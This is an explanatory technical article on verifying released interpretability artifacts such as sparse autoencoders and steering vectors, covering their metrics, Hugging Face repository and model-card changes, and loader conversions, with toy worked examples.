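# Verifying released interpretability artifacts before an experiment: repositories, model cards and reproducibility

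## What is released and what an experiment takes from it

Interpretability research studies the computations inside a trained neural network. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Researchers break activations into components, look for directions in them that correspond to concepts, and edit them to see how the model's output changes.

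The tools for this work are mostly files of numbers, which many researchers download rather than make. An *artifact* is a released file, or set of files, that a later experiment reuses. The *subject model* is the language model under study. Releases range from sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, an old model, to the Gemma Scope suites for Google's Gemma models. Researchers share artifacts partly because making them can take a lot of compute. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) puts the compute for its suite at over 20% of what it took to train GPT-3.

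### Sparse autoencoders and direction vectors

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ with $n$ coordinates into a longer list of $M$ numbers, and its decoder builds an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the activation from that list:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

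Each entry of $f(x)$ is the activation value of one *latent*, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is that latent's direction. The decoder bias $b_{dec}$ is a fixed vector that the SAE adds for every input. Training pushes most entries of $f(x)$ to zero, so only a few directions contribute on any one token.

The activation function $\sigma$ is commonly ReLU, TopK or JumpReLU. ReLU sets negative values to zero. TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold learned separately for each latent. The activation function is as much a part of the artifact as the weights, and it can change between training and release. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) trained 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B with TopK and then converted them to JumpReLU, so that $K$ latents are active on average rather than exactly $K$ on every token.

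A direction vector is a simpler object, a single vector that researchers take to represent a trait or concept. The usual recipe needs two sets of prompts, one in which the concept is present and one in which it is absent. *Selective Steering* (2026) gives the formula for a layer $k$:

$$d^{(k)} = \frac{1}{|D_{pos}|}\sum_{p \in D_{pos}} x^{(k)}(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{neg}|}\sum_{p \in D_{neg}} x^{(k)}(p)$$

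Here $x^{(k)}(p)$ is the activation for prompt $p$. A prompt has many tokens, so the researcher has to choose what to use as its activation. *Persona Matters* (2026) lists three candidates: the average over the prompt, the average over the model's response, and the last token of the prompt. Projecting an activation onto the vector measures the concept, and adding a multiple of the vector to the activation steers the model.

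Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, built a vector of this type for a chat model's default persona. They asked the model the same questions in its normal state and in many roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. They then averaged the activations over the response tokens and subtracted the mean of the role vectors from the mean for the normal state.

### L0, variance explained and spliced loss

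Publishers of SAEs usually describe them by how sparse they are and how well they reconstruct. *L0* is the average number of latents that are active on a token:

$$L0 = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\{f_i(x) > 0\}\Big]$$

*Variance explained* compares the error of the reconstruction with the error of a trivial guess, the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$VE = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

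The fraction of variance explained is 1 for an SAE that reconstructs its input perfectly and 0 for one that returns the mean for every token. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses this definition, while Lieberum and colleagues report the fraction of variance *un*explained.

Neither number involves the subject model's predictions. For that, the researcher runs the subject model with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ and measures its next-token loss, the average negative log-probability of the token that actually comes next. This is the *spliced loss*. In the notation of *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), $CE(\phi)$ is the loss when a function $\phi$ processes the activation at the SAE's site, which makes the spliced loss $CE(\hat{x} \circ f)$. Papers rarely print it raw. They give either the increase over the unmodified model (delta loss) or the share of the loss recovered:

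$$\Delta = CE(\hat{x} \circ f) - CE(\mathrm{Id}) \qquad\qquad \text{recovered} = 1 - \frac{CE(\hat{x} \circ f) - CE(\mathrm{Id})}{CE(\zeta) - CE(\mathrm{Id})}$$

$\mathrm{Id}$ leaves the activation unchanged, and $\zeta$ replaces it with zeros. *SAEBench* (2025) writes the recovered share in a different but algebraically equivalent form.

As a toy example, suppose activations have two coordinates and a ReLU SAE has two latents, $f_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$ with direction $(0, 1)$ and $f_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2 - 1)$ with direction $(0, -1)$. The decoder bias is $(10, 0)$. The text has four tokens, with activations $(10, 1)$, $(10, -1)$, $(10, 3)$ and $(10, -3)$. On the first two tokens, no latent is active and the SAE returns $(10, 0)$. On the other two, one latent is active with value 2, and the SAE returns $(10, 2)$ and $(10, -2)$. L0 is therefore 0.5. Every squared error is 1 and the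 mean squared distance from the mean is 5, so variance explained is $1 - 1/5 = 0.80$. Suppose the subject model's loss is 2.0 unmodified, 2.1 with the SAE spliced in, and 6.0 with the activations replaced by zeros. Delta loss is then 0.1 and the recovered share is $1 - 0.1/4.0 = 0.975$. At a site where zeros raised the loss only to 2.2, the same delta loss would give a recovered share of 0.5, so a recovered share is hard to interpret without knowing the site.

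Subtracting the mean in the formula for variance explained can change the score substantially. He et al. also report "explained variance", but they divide the squared error by $\|x\|^2$ without subtracting a mean. On the toy data, their formula gives 0.99 where the centred one gives 0.80. An SAE with no working latents that returned $(10, 0)$ for every token would score 0 on the centred formula but 0.95 on theirs. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses another version, which takes the variance of the error in each coordinate and so ignores any constant offset in the reconstruction.

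### What a result depends on

A figure such as 0.80 depends on seven things: the subject model's weights, its tokenizer and chat template, the hook point, the artifact file (here, the SAE), the loader, the evaluation text, and the numerical precision. The same seven matter when a researcher projects activations onto a direction vector.

Subject models often come in base and chat versions with nearly the same name. Lieberum and colleagues spliced SAEs trained on base Gemma 2 9B into the chat version, and the loss rose almost as little as it did with SAEs trained on the chat version. The gap was wider when measured by unexplained variance, so whether an SAE works on the chat model depends partly on the metric. For Gemma 3, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides separately fine-tuned SAEs for the chat versions.

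The tokenizer splits text into tokens, and the chat template adds the markers that frame the turns of a conversation. These markers are also tokens and have their own activations. When Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on the chat model, they left out the tokens that open the user's turn because their activations have a much larger norm than those of other tokens.

The hook point is the exact place in the subject model where the experiment reads or changes activations. A layer number is not enough to identify it, because each layer has several possible sites. Gemma Scope covers three in each layer: the attention heads' outputs, the output of the MLP (the layer's feed-forward block), and the residual stream, the running sum that layers pass on to one another. It also counts layers from zero, so its layer 12 is the thirteenth block. Papers can also use the same name for different sites.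 Lieberum and colleagues use "attention output" for activations taken before the attention block's final linear transformation, whereas He and colleagues use it for the output of the attention layer.

The artifact file is hard to identify because a short description fits several files. Gemma Scope contains over 2,000 SAEs, including ones of different sparsity for the same model, layer and site. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* gives the successor suite's sparsity only by label, such as "medium" for an L0 of 30 to 60. The loader, the software that downloads and runs the file, may then convert or rescale the weights before any activation reaches them.

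An SAE's scores depend on the text used to evaluate it. Lieberum and colleagues tested their SAEs on parts of the Pile, a public text collection, and found the smallest delta loss on mathematics problems and the largest on Europarl, a multilingual set of parliamentary proceedings. They suspect the Europarl result is due to the mostly English training data. Scores also depend on token position. In one set of their SAEs, reconstruction error started near zero and rose steeply over the first few tokens of a sequence, so an SAE tested on short snippets will tend to look better than its published scores if the publisher used long sequences. Both Gemma Scope papers computed their main metrics on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens and masked the special tokens for padding and for the start and end of a sequence.

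Numerical precision seems to be the smallest of these concerns. Lieberum and colleagues compared 32-bit arithmetic with the less precise 16-bit format bfloat16 and found a negligible difference in the trade-off between delta loss and L0. But this result describes averages, and a latent close to its threshold can still switch on or off when a value rounds differently.

The table below shows how such changes can affect the toy SAE. The SAE has the same name in every row, and only one thing differs from the original computation.

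| Change | L0 | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Subject model: fine-tuning adds 1 to every second coordinate | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Chat template: one extra token, with activation (100, 0), enters the average | 0.40 | −0.25 |
| Hook point: one layer too late, where the first coordinate is 12 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Loader: it drops the encoder bias | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Precision: rounding turns the 1 of the first token into 1.01 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

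A new file uploaded under the old name, with the encoder bias set to zero, would give the same row as the faulty loader. In that row the reconstruction looks perfect, and only the doubled L0 shows the fault. With the wrong hook point, L0 stays at 0.50 but the centred variance explained falls to zero. The uncentred formula of He and colleagues would still give 0.97 in that case, and the coordinate-by-coordinate version would stay at 0.80. The numbers are invented and real cases are messier, but a researcher who checks only one metric, or does not know which formula it uses, can miss a serious error.

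### Repositories and model cards

Artifacts usually sit in a *repository*, a folder that the hosting site stores with its full history of changes. The weights for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope are on Hugging Face, a site for models and datasets, while code is more often on GitHub. Each saved change is a *commit*, and its identifier, the commit hash, refers to one exact state of all the files. A *branch* is a name for a line of work. It points to the latest commit and moves forward whenever somebody adds another, so "the main branch" can mean different files in March and in June. A *tag* is a name for one commit, typically a release. By convention it stays on that commit, but the repository's owner can move or delete it.

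The *model card* is the documentation page of a model repository. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes it as a text file, README.md, with some metadata, and says it should cover what the model is, its intended uses and its training parameters. Datasets have cards too, which matters when the evaluation text comes from a dataset. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* states that publishing a model does not require a card. Since the card and the weights are separate files, the author can change either without updating the other.

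### Reproducing and replicating

Checking a result can mean reproducing it or replicating it, though fields use these terms differently. Here, *reproducing* means repeating a computation with the same materials (the same artifact, subject model, code and text). The numbers should match, apart from small differences that hardware or random sampling can cause, and a larger mismatch means that one of the seven dependencies has changed. *Replicating* means testing a finding with new materials, such as freshly generated responses, other prompts or another subject model. A successful reproduction does not show that the finding is true, because it repeats any errors in the original code, such as reading activations from the wrong layer.

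In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt the Assistant Axis for Qwen3-32B, one of the models Lu and colleagues studied, from new responses for a random sample of 30 roles and 50 questions. Their English vector had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Two independent runs of their own procedure had a similarity of 0.969, so the published vector matches theirs about as closely as theirs match each other.

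They then translated the prompts into 30 other languages and extracted a vector in each. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. Two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886 to each other, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the low figure. The English vector thus replicates well in English, but someone who used it on Swahili text would be using a rather different direction from the one that Swahili prompts produce.

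A researcher who builds a new vector and gets the published steering effect has replicated the finding, even if the new vector is very different from the original. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) compared seven types of training prompt. The resulting vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions, but their overall steering performance was similar.

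## How and why repositories and model cards change after release

Reproducing a result requires the original files, but scripts commonly load files by repository name, which by default fetches the newest commit on the main branch. Owners keep changing their repositories after release. Most of these commits don't affect a later experiment, but a few change every number in it. The table lists the common kinds of change, the usual reason for each, and the effect on an experiment that loads the repository by name.

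| Change | Usual reason | Effect on a later experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Card text edited | Better instructions, a new licence, labels for search | None on the computation, though readers may copy different settings from the card |
| Files added | A safer or smaller format, more variants | None, unless the loader prefers the new file |
| Files reformatted or moved | A change in the software that reads them | Same numbers if the conversion is exact; an error if the script expects the old path |
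| Configuration, tokenizer or chat template edited | A bug fix | Different numbers from the same weights |
| Weights replaced | A flaw in training | Different numbers, usually with no error message |
| Repository renamed | Clearer names, or room for a new version | None while the site redirects the old name; different weights if the owner reuses it |
| Repository restricted or deleted | Licensing, policy, cost | The download fails; local copies still work |

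The most worrying changes are those after which the script still runs and returns plausible numbers, because users can mistake those numbers for valid results. A failed download wastes time, but users can see that it failed.

### Card edits and the Gemma Scope repositories

Publishers edit cards to add instructions, correct mistakes or help people find the repository. The landing repository for Lieberum and colleagues' Gemma Scope shows card edits separately from changes to weights, because it holds only a card, a licence file and some animations, and the SAEs are in other repositories. Its README file grew from 832 bytes at the sixth commit to 5.23 kB by the 12th, 5.53 kB by the 22nd and 6.73 kB by the 37th.

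Some of these edits are small but affect how people can use the repository. reach-vb's *Update README.md*, the 22nd commit, added one line of metadata on 31 July 2024 that named SAELens, a software package for training and running SAEs, as the repository's library. The line can lead a new user to a particular loader, but it doesn't change the weights. At that commit, the card also listed a licence that forbids commercial use. The repository later switched to one that allows it, which matters legally to companies but doesn't affect the activations.

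The weights have a much shorter history. Google's *gemma-scope-9b-it-res* holds residual-stream SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. In October 2024, its folder of layer 9 SAEs with about 16,000 latents had only one commit, which uploaded the files.

This is thin evidence that cards change after release and weights don't. The comparison covers a whole repository of documentation but only one folder of weights out of many. It was also made about two months after the upload, so it doesn't cover later changes. A single commit doesn't prove that the files never changed, because an owner can squash a branch's history into one commit, which hides the earlier states. Squashing seems unlikely here, since the commit message comes from Hugging Face's bulk upload tool.

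A high number of commits is also a poor measure of how long a card keeps changing. Gemma Scope's landing repository had 22 of its 37 commits by the end of July 2024, around the time of the release. The landing repository for Gemma Scope 2 had only five commits in March 2026. One of them added RENAME.md, a file the same size as the README. It was probably added by mistake, and McDougall and colleagues had not removed it.

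Cards also change in the repositories that hold weights. The repository gemma-scope-2b-pt-res contains SAEs for the base version of Gemma 2 2B. On 31 July, *Update README.md* (reach-vb, 2024) added one line to its card, and two days later a second *Update README.md* (ArthurConmy, 2024) added six lines and removed one. A new commit to such a repository therefore doesn't necessarily mean new weights. The landing repository's commit hash pins the text of its card but none of the SAEs.

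### Files, formats and settings

Owners often add a second copy of the weights in another format. Opening a file in the older PyTorch format can run arbitrary code, so Hugging Face has encouraged a replacement called safetensors, which stores only the numbers. Much of the conversion is automatic. Castaño, Franch and colleagues (2023) found in *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* that a conversion bot, SFconvertbot, was among the most common authors on the site.

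People add such files by hand too. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) describes a compressed version of the chat model Vicuna 13B whose owner uploaded a safetensors file with the message "Safetensor added. Use this." An exact copy does no harm, but the loader or the user then has to choose between two files under the same model name. If the owner later corrects only one of them, two researchers with the same commit can run different models.

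Moving or reformatting files usually follows a change in the surrounding software. Castaño and colleagues also give the example of Falcon-40B, a language model from the Technology Innovation Institute, whose owners added settings to the configuration file in a commit titled "Move to in-library checkpoint (for real this time)". "In-library" means that the Transformers library now supplies the code that runs the model, which the repository previously included. The weights can be identical before and after such a move, and the model's outputs should be too if both versions of the code do the same arithmetic.

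Small configuration edits can have larger effects. One commit to the image model basil_mix added a scaling factor to a component's settings. The weights file did not change, but any software that reads the new setting will multiply by a different number.

Language models have the same problem with chat templates. The commit list for a converted copy of Gemma 4 31B from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, includes the entry "New Gemma chat template update by Google", which was added after the original upload. A researcher who downloaded the model before and after that commit could feed it different tokens for the same conversation, which is the kind of change that spoiled the toy SAE's score.

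Some fixes of this type affect only certain experiments. Palo Alto Networks' list for the 12B version of Gemma 4 includes a correction to one weight matrix, which the maintainer stored at higher precision to prevent an overflow. The fix concerns the component that handles images and audio, so a text-only experiment should give the same numbers with either file.

### Replaced weights: the Pythia suite

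Owners replace weights mostly because they found a problem in the training. A clear example is Pythia, a suite of language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. *Pythia* (2023) presents the suite as a tool for scientific research on language models, so many of its users care about how the models work internally.

On 20 January 2023, EleutherAI, the research group behind the suite, renamed the models so that their names reflected the parameters of both the embedding and unembedding layers. On 3 April it released new versions of all the models and kept the old ones available as "v0", according to a copy of the project's changelog at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

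The old repositories show signs of the handover. In EleutherAI's *pythia-1b-deduped-v0* (2023), the card dates from 9 February 2023, and a commit on 29 March, five days before the new release, added the v0 tag. This suggests that the repository was originally named pythia-1b-deduped and that EleutherAI later gave that name to the retrained model. The dates do not prove this, but if it is right, an unchanged script that loaded pythia-1b-deduped would have used different weights in February and April.

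EleutherAI retrained the suite to remove inconsistencies between models of different sizes. Three sizes had used batches of 4 million tokens, while the others used 2 million. The learning rate had fallen to a tenth of its starting value in the models up to 2.8B but to zero in the two largest. The new 1B model used bfloat16 because training in fp16, another 16-bit format, had corrupted the model late in the run. These corrections are sensible, particularly for a suite meant for comparing models of different sizes.

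EleutherAI found no difference in benchmark performance between the two versions. That may be enough for someone who only wants the model's answers, but it is little help to interpretability researchers, because two training runs can reach the same accuracy with quite different internal activations, and an SAE or direction vector fits the activations of one particular run. A benchmark check would not have distinguished the new model from the old one. The changelog mentions one internal difference: a faster implementation of attention seems to have affected the range of the models' outputs in some cases.

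EleutherAI managed this replacement well by keeping the old weights, labelling them and documenting the changes. But users still had to know that there was a changelog, and if their scripts still ran, they had no reason to look for one.

It is unclear whether publishers of SAEs or direction vectors did the same thing in 2025 or 2026. There is no well-known case, but that is weak evidence that it did not happen, because the large repository studies do not separate SAEs from other models, and a quiet replacement leaves little trace outside the commit list. Publishers do have a motive, since researchers have found training bugs in released SAEs, including a set for GPT-2 Small.

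### Renamed, restricted and deleted repositories

Renaming a repository is harmless at first, because Hugging Face and GitHub redirect the old name to the new one. The redirect ends if the owner creates another repository under the old name. If the owner publishes a new release there, code that still uses the old name will load the new weights instead of the original ones.

Owners can also delete a repository, make it private, or require users to request access. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that open weights make stable versions possible, since a researcher can keep running a known copy, but do not guarantee them, because the owner may update or withdraw the model. If the repository is gone, a researcher's local copy helps readers repeat the experiment only if the licence allows the researcher to share the files.

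The disappearances with the most precise dates are of models that a provider runs on its own servers. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) took its measurements from 30 May to 11 June 2026. It later re-queried all fifteen models it had originally named and found that ten were gone by 17 August. The provider returned an error with an explicit retirement date, which rules out a temporary outage. These losses are worse than a deleted repository because users of a hosted model never had the weights. Downloadable files probably disappear much more slowly.

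A repository can also stop working even if its owner changes nothing. *Bolo* (2026) used the official Hugging Face code to run models with above-average download counts. Many failed, often because the software environment lacked a package they needed.

### How often owners change their repositories

The most detailed commit counts come from a 2023 study by Castaño and colleagues, which covers more than 380,000 models and 2,760,224 commits on Hugging Face as of 6 November 2023. The median model had three commits, but a few repositories with very large totals raised the mean to 7.16. Some of those totals came from scripts that uploaded the weights again after every training step. The median gap between commits was 27 minutes, but the mean was 52.6 days. A typical repository therefore probably gets most of its commits in one sitting, with an occasional change weeks or months later, when other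 people may already depend on the files.

Castaño and colleagues also trained a classifier to sort commits by their messages. It labelled 89.3% as "perfective", meaning improvements or routine updates, and only 2.46% as corrections of errors. These labels are based on a commit's stated purpose, so they do not show whether the model computes the same thing afterwards. The perfective class includes messages such as "Update tokenizer.json" and "update pytorch_model.bin", and the latter can mean an entirely new set of weights. In a manual check of 125 messages, the classifier was right 86% of the time.

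Castaño and colleagues found that the share of edits touching the main weights file fell over a repository's life, though not to zero. This fits the single commit on the Gemma Scope folder, but the study averages over all kinds of models. They put 16.4% of models in a high-maintenance group, which averaged 28.7 commits and about 11,390 downloads, compared with 3.0 commits and 241 downloads for the rest. Researchers who build on popular models can therefore expect more changes than the median of three commits.

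In the 2024 follow-up, Castaño and colleagues randomly sampled 50,000 models from the same snapshot and used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to classify each commit. They refined the instructions until its labels agreed closely with their own on samples of 35 commits. The largest class was "training infrastructure", with 73,438 of 235,128 commits. However, the classes were designed for machine-learning software and do not correspond well to the effects that matter here. For example, the new safetensors file for Vicuna counts as a change to "output data".

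For the full snapshot, the follow-up counts edits by file name:

| File | Edits |
|---|---|
| .gitattributes (repository settings) | 381,570 |
| README.md (the card) | 224,789 |
| config.json | 184,631 |
| pytorch_model.bin (weights) | 137,669 |
| tokenizer_config.json | 137,196 |
| tokenizer.json | 98,806 |

These counts appear to include the first upload of each file, because Hugging Face normally creates .gitattributes with the repository and the number of edits to it is almost the same as the number of models. The 137,669 edits to weights files are therefore an upper limit on replacements under that file name, and the actual number may be far lower. Configuration and tokenizer files seem to deserve as much attention as the weights, since owners upload or edit them at least as often.

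Tags could mark the versions users are meant to rely on, but they were rare in 2023. Castaño and colleagues found tagged releases in just over 550 of the roughly 380,000 models, about one in 700.

Hugging Face has grown since then. *Bolo* collected 2,250,578 models, almost six times as many as the 2023 snapshot. The old figures describe how people used the site when it was smaller, and the current rate of weight replacement may be higher or lower.

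### What names and documentation record

Owners who don't use tags tend to put the version in the repository name. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, examined the releases of 52,227 language models and found 148 naming practices. They also found that 40.87% of the changes to weight files appeared in neither the version names nor the documentation.

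The 41% is a share of changes to weight files, not of models. A researcher who relied on the model's name and card would have missed about two in five of these changes, although the commit history normally lists a new file even when the name and card do not mention it.

Version numbers in names were not very informative either. Ajibode and colleagues sorted the differences between versions into nine categories and found that "major" and "minor" versions did not differ significantly in the types of change, although major versions had more changes on average (31 against 10). In ordinary software, a new major number means that users' code may break, but on Hugging Face the choice between major and minor often seems to have been arbitrary.

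A second source of confusion is that many projects are split between two sites, with training code on GitHub and weights on Hugging Face. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025) followed 325 model families with 904 variants in *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models and their GitHub repositories*. They distinguished eight patterns of activity by which site changed first, how much the activity on the two sites overlapped and how intense it was. The most common pattern, "Disperse" (39.4%), had little overlap and long delays, often because work continued on one site after it had stopped on the other. Changes on GitHub took an average of 15.82 days to appear on Hugging Face.

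One of their examples is an Indonesian version of BERT, an older language model. Its owner created the Hugging Face repository on 23 June 2020 and did not change it until 22 September. During July and August, the GitHub repository received a corrected card, a training script and changes to the base model in the code. Only a few of these updates later reached Hugging Face, mainly configuration files and converted weights. Someone who consulted the GitHub code that autumn to understand the downloaded model could easily have been reading about a different version.

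The average delay needs careful interpretation because the study measured whether related activity happened at about the same time on the two sites, and did not trace individual changes from one to the other. Ajibode and colleagues regard their figures as a lower limit on the mismatch. Similarly, a fix to an SAE's training code on GitHub does not show that anyone retrained the weights on Hugging Face, and new weights may come from code that is not yet public.

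In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use them in software on GitHub. Publishers cited time pressure and technical complexity as reasons for leaving changes undocumented. The two groups also disagreed about where important metadata belongs, so a publisher can record a fact in one place while users look for it in another. Fewer than one in ten of the people invited took part, and those who did may care about documentation more than most.

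*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found model cards for 67.04% of the models on Hugging Face, so about a third had no card to keep up to date. The median card was about 238 words long, which leaves little room for a changelog.

Users can protect against these changes by loading a model at a specific commit, which matters more the longer they use the model. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, studied 323 GitHub projects that load pre-trained models. The projects changed their models about a third as often as their ordinary software libraries, and they tended to add new models rather than replace old ones. A model name can therefore stay in a project's code through many releases while the files it refers to can change. These are software projects rather than interpretability experiments, but research code commonly loads models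 with the same one-line call, which fetches the owner's latest upload unless the user specifies a commit hash.

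## How loading software changes what the same weights compute

A commit hash fixes the files' contents, but two researchers with the same files can still get different numbers. An SAE's weights are only arrays, and the loader has to turn them into a computation. It may rescale the weights, fold one bias into another or replace the activation function, and these choices can change between package versions.

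### From a release name to a running SAE

SAELens loads a Gemma Scope SAE with a single call that takes a release name, such as gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical, and the name of an SAE within that release, such as layer_12/width_16k/canonical. The call runs several steps that the user doesn't see, and any of them can go wrong.

The loader first looks up the name in a list that comes with the package. The name gives a layer and a width but no sparsity, so the list determines which of several SAEs "canonical" refers to. Such lists can contain mistakes. SAELens's release notes, copied by the security company Safety, include corrections of a wrong width for Llama Scope and of a typo in the list. An entry that points to a missing file causes an error, but one that points to the wrong SAE may load normally. Upgrading the package can also change which SAE a name refers to, even if the repository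 hasn't changed.

The loader then downloads the files. The documentation's examples give no commit hash for this step.

A loader also needs the SAE's settings. SAELens's own format stores the dimensions, architecture and hook point in a configuration file, cfg.json, alongside the weights. Gemma Scope's format is a single file of arrays, according to Docs.rs' *candle-mi 0.1.5*, the documentation for a separate loader written in Rust. Without a configuration file, a loader has to take the hook point and other settings from its own list or code.

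In SAELens's 2024 source code, the saved settings included whether to subtract the decoder bias before encoding, how to normalise the input, and whether to begin the text with a start token. If one of these is missing, the loader has to use a default, which may not match how the publisher trained the SAE.

The loader also converts the weights to its own conventions. Some conversion errors are obvious. For example, packages differ in whether they store the encoder matrix or its transpose, but the wrong orientation causes a shape error because an SAE has far more latents than inputs. Errors in biases, scales and thresholds are harder to notice because the shapes still match.

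Finally, the user has to supply activations. An SAE in SAELens accepts any tensor (array of numbers) with the right number of coordinates, so it would process activations from the wrong layer without raising an error. In one example from the documentation, a Gemma Scope SAE encodes and reconstructs a tensor of random numbers with 2,304 coordinates, the width of Gemma 2 2B.

### Subtracting the decoder bias

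Many SAEs subtract the decoder bias from the activation before encoding it. If $z$ is the list of numbers that goes into the activation function $\sigma$, these SAEs compute

$$z = W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc} = W_{enc}\,x + (b_{enc} - W_{enc}\,b_{dec})$$

A loader that doesn't subtract the decoder bias gives the same result only if it replaces the encoder bias with

$$b'_{enc} = b_{enc} - W_{enc}\,b_{dec}$$

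This works for ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK alike, because $z$ is the same before any of them applies.

Suppose that for one latent the encoder weights give 6 on the activation and 4 on the decoder bias, and the encoder bias is −1. The correct value is $6 - 4 - 1 = 1$. If the loader neither subtracts the decoder bias from the activation nor folds it into the encoder bias, it gets $6 - 1 = 5$. If it does both, it gets $6 - 4 - 4 - 1 = -3$, which ReLU sets to 0.

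An SAE can also pass a test of this step by accident. In the toy SAE from earlier, the decoder bias is $(10, 0)$ and both latents depend only on the second coordinate of the input, so subtracting the bias doesn't change their activations.

In SAELens, the setting apply_b_dec_to_input controls whether the decoder bias is subtracted from the input before encoding. The 2024 code subtracted it by default, although the setting's description in the same file called this "Not currently advised". An SAE trained with the defaults therefore has to be loaded differently from one trained as the description advised. The comment at the top of the candle-mi code describes an encoder without this subtraction, which is right for some SAEs. For the others, the loader has to adjust the encoder bias elsewhere in its code. When researchers disagreed about a set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small, one explanation they considered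 was a mishandled decoder bias.

### Scaling the inputs

Activations have very different sizes in different models and layers, so publishers often multiply them by a constant $c$ before training, which lets the same training settings work in more places. In the 2024 code of SAELens, the setting "expected_average_only_in" uses

$$c = \frac{\sqrt{n}}{\text{mean of } \|x\|}$$

where $n$ is the number of coordinates. The average norm after scaling is then $\sqrt{n}$, which is 48 for Gemma 2 2B. If the average norm were 240 before scaling, $c$ would be 0.2.

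The SAE learns to reconstruct the scaled activation $cx$:

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,(cx) + b_{enc}), \qquad c\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Moving $c$ into the encoder matrix and dividing the second equation by $c$ gives an SAE for raw activations:

$$f = \sigma((c\,W_{enc})\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = \frac{W_{dec}}{c}\,f + \frac{b_{dec}}{c}$$

The encoder bias and any JumpReLU thresholds stay the same because the input to the activation function hasn't changed. The conversion also works for an SAE that subtracts its decoder bias, since $W_{enc}(cx - b_{dec})$ equals $c\,W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}/c)$.

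Suppose $c = 0.2$ and the loader skips this conversion. A latent with an encoder bias of −1 and an encoder output of 10 on the raw activation should have the value $0.2 \times 10 - 1 = 1$, but its value is 9. A latent with the same bias and an encoder output of 4 should be off, since $0.8 - 1$ is negative, but its value is 3, so L0 rises. If the loader applies the conversion twice, the first latent's value before the activation function is $0.04 \times 10 - 1 = -0.6$, so it turns off.

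The error is harder to detect in an SAE with small biases. If all the biases were zero, a ReLU or TopK SAE would reconstruct raw activations equally well with or without the conversion. Without it, the activation values would be five times too large, but the decoder directions would be a fifth of the correct length, so the two errors would cancel. L0 and variance explained would look right. An experiment that used a published activation value as a cut-off, for example to count how often a latent exceeds 2, would still give wrong results.

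The scaling constant has to be the one from training. SAELens's 2024 code estimated it from 1,000 batches of activations by default, and a new estimate on other text would differ somewhat. The same code had a setting, "constant_norm_rescale", that scaled each activation separately to a norm of $\sqrt{n}$ and undid this after decoding. Because the factor differs from token to token, no fixed change to the weights can replace this step, and the loader has to perform it every time the SAE runs.

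SAELens repeatedly changed how it handles the constant. Safety's copy of the 2024 release notes lists a fix to activation rescaling "so normalisation works". According to the same copy, around version 3.12 the trainer began to fold the constant into the weights at the end of training, and the loader could read precomputed constants and fold those in. A later release saved the constant with each checkpoint. An older file may therefore hold folded or unfolded weights, and the normalisation setting in its configuration doesn't show which unless the software updated the setting after folding.

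### Decoder norms and the choice of latents

Decoder directions can have different lengths. Let $n_i$ be the norm of latent $i$'s direction. It is often convenient to divide every direction by its norm, so that a latent's activation value equals the length of the vector it adds to the reconstruction. To keep the reconstruction the same, the loader has to multiply the activation value by $n_i$. For ReLU this is easy, because $n_i$ is positive:

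$$n_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_i) = \mathrm{ReLU}(n_i z_i)$$

The loader multiplies row $i$ of the encoder matrix and entry $i$ of the encoder bias by $n_i$. The same latents are active and the reconstruction is unchanged, but the activation values are on a different scale.

After the conversion, the encoder produces $n_i z_i$ for a JumpReLU latent with threshold $\theta_i$, so the loader must also multiply the threshold by $n_i$ to keep the latent active on the same inputs. If the threshold stays at $\theta_i$, a latent with $z_i = 3$, $\theta_i = 2$ and $n_i = 0.5$ turns off, because 1.5 is less than 2. Latents with short directions then activate too rarely and latents with long ones too often, and the two errors can partly cancel in L0.

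TopK is different because it compares latents with one another. Take an SAE with two latents, $k = 1$, $z = (3, 2)$ and $n = (0.5, 1)$:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | TopK selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoder output | 3 | 2 | Latent 1 |
| After multiplying by decoder norms | 1.5 | 2 | Latent 2 |

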